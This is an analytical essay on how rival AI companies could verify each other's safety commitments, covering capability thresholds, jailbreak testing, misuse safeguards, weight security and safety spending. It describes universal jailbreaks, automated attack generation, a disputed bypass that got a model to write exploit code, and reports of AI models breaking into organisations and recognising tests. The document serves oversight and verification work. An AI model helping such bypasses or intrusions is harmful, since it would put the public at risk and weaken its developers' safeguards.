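| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm in reference scenarios | Extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
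| Microsoft, High | A person with medium skills, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one if an expert | A "meaningful uplift" |
| Meta, Outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeed at complex laboratory work | What frontier AI would "uniquely enable" |

The measured effect of a new model depends on how a threshold is worded. In a hypothetical trial, 10 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent with AI models already on the market and 30 per cent with a new model. Under OpenAI's wording, which compares the new model with the 2021 tools, the success rate triples. If Meta's "uniquely" excludes help that other models already give, the new model adds only five percentage points. Google DeepMind's wording also requires a forecast of harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack. If one analyst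 expects two attempts in a decade and another expects 20, their estimates of harm from the same model would differ tenfold.

Companies also change their thresholds. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, the higher of its two thresholds covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The September system card instead describes that threshold as a model that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It isn't obvious which threshold a model would reach first. An agreement that referred only to "each company's highest biology threshold" would therefore let a company change its obligations by rewriting its policy.

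Someone must then judge whether the test results show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, it had teams of experts work on difficult biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

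Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. A rival needs the answer, because without it no published score can show that Anthropic broke its promise. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that the staff considered the evidence honestly, but would have to rely on its own opinion to decide whether the model could replace a rare expert. That puts the judgement close to grade 4.

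Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the same model had not crossed its line for automated AI research. METR estimated that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's policy sets the line at a doubling of AI progress, which is not quite the same quantity, but the estimate is close enough to two that reasonable people could disagree about whether the model crossed the line.

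A numerical threshold would remove much of this discretion. The frameworks of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, already rely heavily on benchmark scores. But companies can game a known benchmark, and a model's score on a biology test may not reliably show whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

### A common tester

If one outside body gave every company's models the same tests, with the same effort and scoring rules, the scores would at least be comparable. AISI already does some of this. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems in areas including chemistry, biology and hacking, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also places models from different companies on one scale for cyber abilities. In February 2026, it estimated that these abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack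 simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

An agreement could attach a promise to such a test. For example, a company might have to add protections if its model completes a simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts would be too few. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in the long run would miss the threshold about one time in six, and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would reach it more than one time in three. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, both error rates fall below 3 per cent.

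Even with a common tester, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and the tester may miss an ability that someone with more time would find. Companies would also have to agree on a threshold, which may be harder than agreeing on a test. Rivals also need to know which company's model was tested. According to Ifeng, AISI's December report gives a score for a recent model code-named Derwent without disclosing who made it. A competitor could learn from this that somebody had such a model, but couldn't hold any particular company to a promise.

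Testing by AISI is also voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time in September, when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. AISI tested the next version before its release, but voluntary testing offers little assurance about the models a company would most like to keep from inspection.

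Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests a partial remedy. Before a large training run, a company would declare how capable it expects the model to be, which thresholds the model might approach, which outside bodies will test it, and how many weeks they will have. Others could compare the expected capability with the declared compute and data, and ask about any mismatch. Belfield thinks companies could avoid antitrust trouble by publishing this information or giving it to a government, instead of sharing it privately among a few competitors. If Anthropic had publicly promised before training that AISI would test Mythos 5.1, its rivals could have seen on the day of release that it had broken the promise, even without the test results.

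## Safeguards against misuse

A company whose model has crossed a capability threshold can still sell the model if it adds safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help. Safeguards work only while the company runs the model itself, because someone who steals the weights can run a copy without them. A rival can test safeguards more easily than most of a competitor's other safety work, because anyone with an account can ask the model a dangerous question. But this tests only some of the layers of protection.

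### The layers on a public model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four main layers of safeguards. First, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Second, a fast classifier flags any part of a conversation about hacking or about biological and chemical risks, and another model reads those passages and blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. Third, accounts that trigger enough warnings get a closer review, sometimes by a person, and may lose access. Fourth, identity checks let verified security researchers and life-science organisations apply for looser limits.

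Anthropic's Fable models have similar layers, but a blocked request doesn't always end in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the filters block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who missed the notice would mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable's.

| Layer | What an ordinary customer can test | What stays hidden |
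|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Whether a dangerous request gets an answer | Whether the model or a filter stopped it |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The same | The filters' rules and scores |
| Account monitoring | Whether the company restricts the customer's own account | The threshold for a ban, and how other accounts fare |
| Identity checks | What an applicant has to submit | Whom the company approves, and for what |

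Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders struggle to tell which layer of safeguards stopped a request. Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous requests get through. The model might be refusing 99 per cent while the filter catches none of the rest, or refusing 90 per cent while the filter catches nine in ten of the rest. An agreement that requires particular layers is therefore harder to check than one that limits how many dangerous requests get through.

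Companies can measure each layer of their safeguards separately. OpenAI found that the filters on its earlier GPT-5.6 model caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the hacking cases in a deliberately hard test set. A customer could not repeat this measurement, because the model's own refusals would interfere with the test.

### Why failed attacks prove little

A rival that gets dangerous help from a competitor's model has proved that the safeguards have a weakness. A rival that tries 300 times and fails has learned much less. Setting the chance that n independent attempts all fail to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate per attempt, p, that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

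(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 random attempts without success, the rival can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. That isn't very reassuring, since at a 1 per cent rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once.

The rule also assumes that attempts are random, but a determined attacker notices what fails and changes approach. An attacker who finds a general method can reuse it on almost any request. If an expert made one attempt a minute for seven hours and failed every time, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.7 per cent. She might then find a method that works nearly every time, partly because of what she learned from the 420 failures.

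In OpenAI's own tests, refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On one fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, refused only 5.8 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI had used other AI models to write attacks that would get past its earlier models, so Sol's rate doesn't describe everyday use. The test also doesn't show how Astra would do against attacks written for it, although half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The models were tested without the filters.

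OpenAI also ran a harder test with automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their strategy. It counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. A rival would learn more from these results than from a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts, but the results still depend on how good the attackers are.

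### How long experts need

AISI measures how much time and effort its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. They pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI said it had found one in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. Since even careful companies' models have jailbreaks, finding one doesn't show that a competitor has been careless, and the effort needed to find it is better evidence.

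The table lists AISI's results alongside two that companies reported. The AISI results include its first published tests, from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, and a more recent result from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

| When | Model | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four models | AISI | Harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when testers repeated basic attacks five times |
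| 2024–25 | Two leading systems, released six months apart | AISI | Universal jailbreak for biology in 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model | AISI | Hacking tips after about 6 hours |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | AISI | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours |
| Before June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Governments, private firms and Anthropic staff | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours |
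| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours is progress, though it is based on one evaluation of each system. For the weaker system, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability, while the stronger one required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also points out that a model can comply with a dangerous request and still give advice that is inaccurate or that a novice couldn't use.

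In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI models, says that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He adds that requests which companies have worked less hard to block can take only about 10 minutes. A company can therefore report excellent results on biology while defending poorly against other kinds of misuse. Rivals can't infer much about a model's safeguards from how advanced it is, since AISI found that capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI doesn't name the developers, so rivals can tell from its figures that some company is far behind, but not which one.

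Many of these testers could see things that customers can't. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, the exact wording of its policies and the filters' decisions in real time. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI also supplied versions of its models without some of their usual guardrails, and switched off certain protections so that AISI could examine the others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar access for British and American government testers, and concludes that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation can. A rival with an ordinary account would probably need much longer than AISI to find weaknesses, so it would learn very little if it gave up after a day.

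The two results without a serious jailbreak are encouraging but call for some caution. AISI was among Fable 5's testers, which makes that result hard to dismiss, although Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also said that an outside bounty programme, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, had run to more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. For Astra, OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it then added protections against them.

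All these numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI ran automated attacks against GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to one Nvidia A100 chip running for 80 years. The best attack at first succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a poor measure of how hard a model is to break.

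### The dispute over Fable 5

Even a successful attack may not show how much the weakness matters. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have broken it, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of the research, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

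Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Although Anthropic was defending its own product, its argument is fairly strong because anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

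Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models, but it also develops its own, so this was close to one developer testing another's safeguards. Park (2026), in *Amazon CEO Sparked Government Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns with the White House himself. There is no sign that Amazon wanted to harm a competitor, and as an investor it had reasons not to. But a less friendly rival might notice that a leading model was off the market for almost three weeks because of a bypass whose importance was disputed. Without someone neutral to judge such findings, companies in an agreement would have a commercial reason to raise false alarms.

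### Obstacles for a rival

A rival that wants to test safeguards usually has to break the other company's rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes images, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing work. The suspensions came without warning or refunds, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees. A large company could afford the fees, but it would still lose access in the middle of a test.

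The law adds to the risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue over attempts to bypass technical protections on copyrighted material. It is unclear how far either law covers jailbreaks. But some violations of section 1201 are crimes if committed wilfully and for commercial advantage, and a prosecutor could more easily suspect that motive in a competitor than in a university researcher.

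A company may also treat a known tester differently without meaning to. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk. In this setting, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. A rival that sends hundreds of dangerous prompts will probably end up in that setting and measure better protection than a new attacker would face on the first day. A dishonest company could also recognise the rival's payment details and apply stricter protection on purpose.

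The parties could deal with this by letting a neutral tester open accounts under names the company doesn't know. The tester would send the same prompts from these accounts and from one the company knows is the tester's, then compare the answers using the statistical check that can reveal a substituted model. Identity checks would make it harder to open the undisclosed accounts, so the companies would have to agree in advance to allow them.

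### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments to protect outside testers, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting weaknesses. Such rules typically require the tester to report a weakness promptly and keep the details confidential for about 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

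Under the technical safe harbour, a company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals.

One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what people did, not on who they say they are, and covers only those who can later show that they followed the rules. That works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to ban an account while the suspicious requests are arriving. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it would also slow them down.

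In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for a safe harbour to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the original proposal, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if others bring claims. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but it may not cover all AI research.

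None of this was meant for competitors. OpenAI's extension covers academic work, and a company that tests a rival's product may struggle to show that it acted mainly to improve safety. Anthropic now runs a programme through HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, but the reports go to Anthropic. An agreement could adapt the existing wording to name the other parties as permitted testers and let them send their findings to a shared reviewer. It could also borrow a clause from the 2024 proposal, in which the company promises not to limit research because it conflicts with the company's interests.

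### Safeguards with no outside trace

Even with full permission to query a company's chatbot, a rival cannot check every safeguard. Many protections work after the conversation has ended, when the company looks for patterns of misuse and decides which accounts to restrict. If the company quietly cut its team of reviewers from 50 people to five, the chatbot's answers would not change, so the rival's queries would not reveal the cut.

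A permitted tester could get a rough estimate of the ban rate by opening 20 unconnected accounts and misusing them all in the same way. If the company had banned none of them after a month, the rule of three would put the rate for such accounts below about 15 per cent. The rule works better here than for jailbreaks because the tester doesn't change tactics after each failure. But the test wouldn't cover other kinds of misuse, and checking the records of the company's reviews would settle the question much faster.

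Special access for trusted customers is another gap. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens the limits for approved security teams. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for code to demonstrate a software flaw under the standard limits and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need this code to check which flaws are serious, but attackers can use it too. Much of the protection therefore depends on whom OpenAI approves. A company could maintain effective public filters but approve customers carelessly, and only someone who could see the customers' applications for access would notice.

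Protections on internal use are the least visible to rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them. It also began monitoring all internal work in which Astra models use tools, with alerts to staff who can stop a job. New models must pass alignment tests before employees can use them as coding agents, and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI says it paused work that didn't meet these rules. Each measure is specific enough to be a provision, but all are grade 3, meaning rivals can check them only with access.

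### "Strong safeguards" or a minimum score

It is unclear what would count as breaking a promise of "strong safeguards". According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Yet the same government had restricted the model while the earlier safeguards were in place. No agreed standard existed for deciding which judgement was right.

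Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's proposed scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. Reviewers may raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

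The scale would give companies a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, but it is an awkward basis for a promise. It compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, so the same failure is rated less serious once another company's model gives the same help freely. One careless developer could therefore lower the ratings for everyone. The rating also depends partly on the tester, because it rises if the tester publishes the jailbreak.

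A minimum score in a shared test would be clearer. For example, companies might promise that experts from a tester they all use, with a stated level of access, will need at least 20 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for biology. Search times vary widely. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, the average of four independent searches would typically be off by about half, and the average of 16 by about a quarter. The test could easily distinguish a system that takes 10 minutes to jailbreak from one that takes seven hours, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 15 hours from 20.

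The test should also count harmless requests that the model refuses, or a company could pass by blocking nearly everything. When SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards for OpenAI, the model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent.

| Promise | Grade | Main weakness |
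|---|---|---|
| "Strong safeguards" | 4 | No act clearly breaks it |
| Minimum refusal rate on shared prompts | 2, if the terms allow testing | Companies can train on the prompts |
| Minimum number of expert hours | 3 | Testers need special access, and skill varies |
| Review of every flagged account within a week | 3 | The company decides what to flag |
| Repair of a reported jailbreak within a set time | 2, for whoever reported it | A slightly different attack may still work |

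A refusal rate on shared prompts is weak evidence that safeguards are good, but it is useful for noticing when they get worse. If a model refuses 97 per cent of 400 prompts one week and 90 per cent the next, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have switched off a filter or made an honest mistake during an update.

The promise to fix a reported jailbreak is the easiest for a rival to check, because the rival already knows the method. It can repeat the attack 300 times after the deadline, and if every attempt fails, the rule of three puts the attack's success rate below about 1 per cent.

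## Weight security, safety staff and research plans

Since safeguards don't protect a stolen model, companies in an agreement would want each other's weights to be secure. They might also want their rivals to employ enough safety staff and stay out of dangerous research. Outsiders can see very little of any of this.

### What a quiet year proves

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND gave companies a common way to talk about weight security. They identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security firm. They also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

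| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

A promise to reach SL3 by June is more precise than a promise of "strong security", but a rival can't see which level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. A rival couldn't learn that from a company's products or buildings.

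A lack of reported thefts doesn't show that a company's defences are good, because victims often don't know that anything was stolen. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic traced break-ins by its own models at three organisations in July 2026, two of the organisations said they hadn't noticed.

Suppose a well-defended company has a 2 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, a badly defended one has a 20 per cent chance, and one theft in four becomes public. The chance of a year without a public theft is then 99.5 per cent for the first company and 95 per cent for the second. A rival that initially thought good and bad defences equally likely would put the chance of good defences at 51 per cent after one year without a public theft, and at 56 per cent after five. A public theft would raise its estimate of the chance of bad defences to 91 per cent, but only after someone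 else had obtained the model.

A company could describe its defences in public, but attackers would read the description too. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again. Even this fairly candid disclosure doesn't show a rival where the gaps are or how much they matter.

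### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

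The three indicators for weight security were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Companies averaged 17 per cent, the lowest score for any of the eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider-threat programme.

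The study scored disclosure, so this result doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would get zero, while one that published a good policy and ignored it could get full marks. The commitment on weights didn't require companies to publish anything. Some of the 11 mostly don't develop models, and Meta had publicly released the weights of its best model.

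Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could undermine it, but note that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping attackers. That seems right for a statement such as "only approved staff can reach the weights". But a careless company could publish the same statement as a careful one, and a rival couldn't tell from the statements which company was which.

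### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents from Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), based on the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft report, adds that the researchers were working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. They exploited flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for sales and administration, and reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models.

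Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes the statement. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

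Both companies had commercial reasons for their version, since Cathedral was looking for government contracts and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but said every company struggles with this.

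Suppose Anthropic had promised its rivals that it would protect its weights at SL3. The rivals would have learned from the intrusion that one route into Anthropic's business systems was open in October, but not whether a thief could have got from there to the weights, because Cathedral apparently didn't reach them and Anthropic then closed the route. On the public evidence, Anthropic would not have broken the promise.

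It may still have lost something valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a research idea, and internal messages about new models contain much more information than that. A provision that mentions only weights would not cover this kind of loss.

Outsiders know about the intrusion because Anthropic invites such attempts and Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security of AI companies. A company that paid no bounties might have had the same weakness without the public finding out. If the parties to an agreement counted reported intrusions against each other, they would mostly penalise companies that invite outsiders to test their security.

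### Certifying a security level

The nearest checkable substitute is a certificate from an independent assessor, who would examine the defences in confidence and publish only the security level. This would give rivals the information they need while revealing little to attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that aims to set requirements for AI data centres, offers a starting point for the top level. A promise to hold a certificate would be grade 3, checkable only with access, although anyone could see whether the certificate existed.

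Companies would then work towards the certificate, but an intruder looks for whatever the standard's list of known measures left out. The sales software in the Cathedral case might well fall outside a certificate that covers the data centres where the weights are. The company might also connect a new supplier's software the week after the assessor leaves.

Practice attacks would help, but only up to a point. If an assessor's ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same reasoning as for failed jailbreaks. At SL5, a realistic test would need something like the resources of an intelligence service. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that companies are unlikely to manage it alone. A first agreement should probably ask for SL3 instead, because an assessor can hire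 people with roughly the same skills as the attackers at that level.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

By contrast, companies can publish their safety spending without danger, but the figure is hard to interpret, as a case involving OpenAI shows.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The shortfall therefore took about ten months to come out, and would have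 taken longer if insiders hadn't talked.

*Fortune*'s sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

The choice matters because compute grows quickly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If a company's compute grows at that rate, it has 64 times as much in the fourth year as in the first. The most demanding reading requires 20 per cent of the original capacity in each of four years, which adds up to 0.8 of one year's original compute. The company could do nothing for three years and still keep the promise by using 0.8/64, or 1.25 per cent, of its compute in the fourth. On the 5 per cent reading, it would need about 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so it may not yet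 be late under the promise's literal wording.

The word "secured" causes more trouble, since it could include capacity that a company has ordered but not yet received. Figures based on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, show how much the total could vary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports what the company spent in the first half of 2026. From the same filing, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the planned spending given in its title, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Twenty per cent of these totals would be about $1.8 billion, $113 billion and $160 billion respectively.

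### What counts as safety

The other half of the fraction is just as flexible. A hypothetical company spends $9 billion on compute in six months, half on serving customers and half on research and training. It spends $180 million on alignment research, $90 million on testing models for dangerous abilities, $450 million on training models to refuse harmful requests, and $540 million on running filters and monitors.

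| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Share of all compute | Share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $180 million | 2% | 4% |
| The above and dangerous-ability tests | $270 million | 3% | 6% |
| The above and training to refuse | $720 million | 8% | 16% |
| The above and filters and monitors | $1,260 million | 14% | 28% |

The same company can report anything from 2 to 28 per cent while describing every job truthfully. It reaches 20 per cent only in the bottom right-hand corner, and the method used there is slightly dubious. The filters mostly run while the model is serving customers, so their cost is included in the safety spending but not in the total.

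Current disclosures and estimates don't show how much of a developer's spending or compute goes to safety research. American accounting rules require public companies to report what they spend on research and development, but the rules don't define safety research. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each developer uses combine research, training and service to customers.

### Papers, vacancies and departures

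Outsiders have tried to measure safety effort from information that companies can't hide. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at AI companies and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate supports a general complaint that the number is small, but it is much too rough to show whether a company that promised to employ 200 safety staff employs only 150.

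Published papers are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by the share of their publications that concern safety, and warns at the start that this share is a dubious proxy for what it is meant to measure. The warning is justified, because companies have good commercial reasons to publish safety work and keep other research secret. Suppose 100 safety researchers each publish one paper a year, while their 900 colleagues publish 90 between them. Safety researchers then make up 10 per cent of the staff but write 53 per cent of the papers. If the company becomes more secretive and the colleagues publish only 45 papers, the safety share rises to 69 per cent without any increase in safety research.

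Job advertisements have the advantage of being current. A rival could use Epoch AI's daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI to track how many mention safety. But one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a company that has just lost half its safety team will advertise more safety jobs than one whose team is staying.

Departures are probably the most informative of these signs, at least when the leaders of a team go together, as they did at OpenAI. A rival can learn less from ordinary turnover. If each of 40 people has a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year, six will leave on average, and ten or more will leave by chance in about one year in 15. Rival laboratories also recruit from the same small group of people, so a high number of departures may only mean that another laboratory offered more money.

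Outside graders combine many such signs. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. The ranking covers much more than staffing and can't show whether a company kept a particular promise, though a company might dislike losing three places in public.

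Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they checked which companies "empower" their trust and safety teams, as the 2023 commitments require. Only Google and Inflection received the point. Inflection's score was based on documents published up to the end of 2024, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff that March, so the documents may have described a team that no longer existed.

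Headcount is also becoming a worse measure, even when companies report it honestly, because AI agents now do much of the work at leading companies. Ten researchers with thousands of agents might achieve more than 100 without them. A promise about compute would probably stay meaningful for longer than one about headcount.

### Putting safety in the accounts

The closest substitute for a promise of real effort is a spending figure in audited accounts. The parties would agree on which activities count and on the total to be spent, and an auditor would check the company's records against both. This provision is grade 3 with an agreed list of activities and grade 4 without one.

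The auditor could read a sample of jobs rather than all of them. Financial auditors often sample a ledger so that each dollar has the same chance of selection, and the same method would work for FLOP. With a sample of 400 and a true share of 20 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points. That is enough to catch a company at 12 per cent, but catching one at 18 would take a sample of several thousand.

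A company aiming at the number can satisfy it cheaply. If the agreement counts chip-hours, for example, the company can give its safety researchers the oldest chips. An Nvidia A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H100, while a GB200 does 2.53 times as much. If safety gets 20 per cent of the chip-hours, all on A100s, and everyone else uses GB200s, then safety gets only about 3 per cent of the computation:

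(0.2 × 0.33) ÷ (0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 2.53) ≈ 0.03

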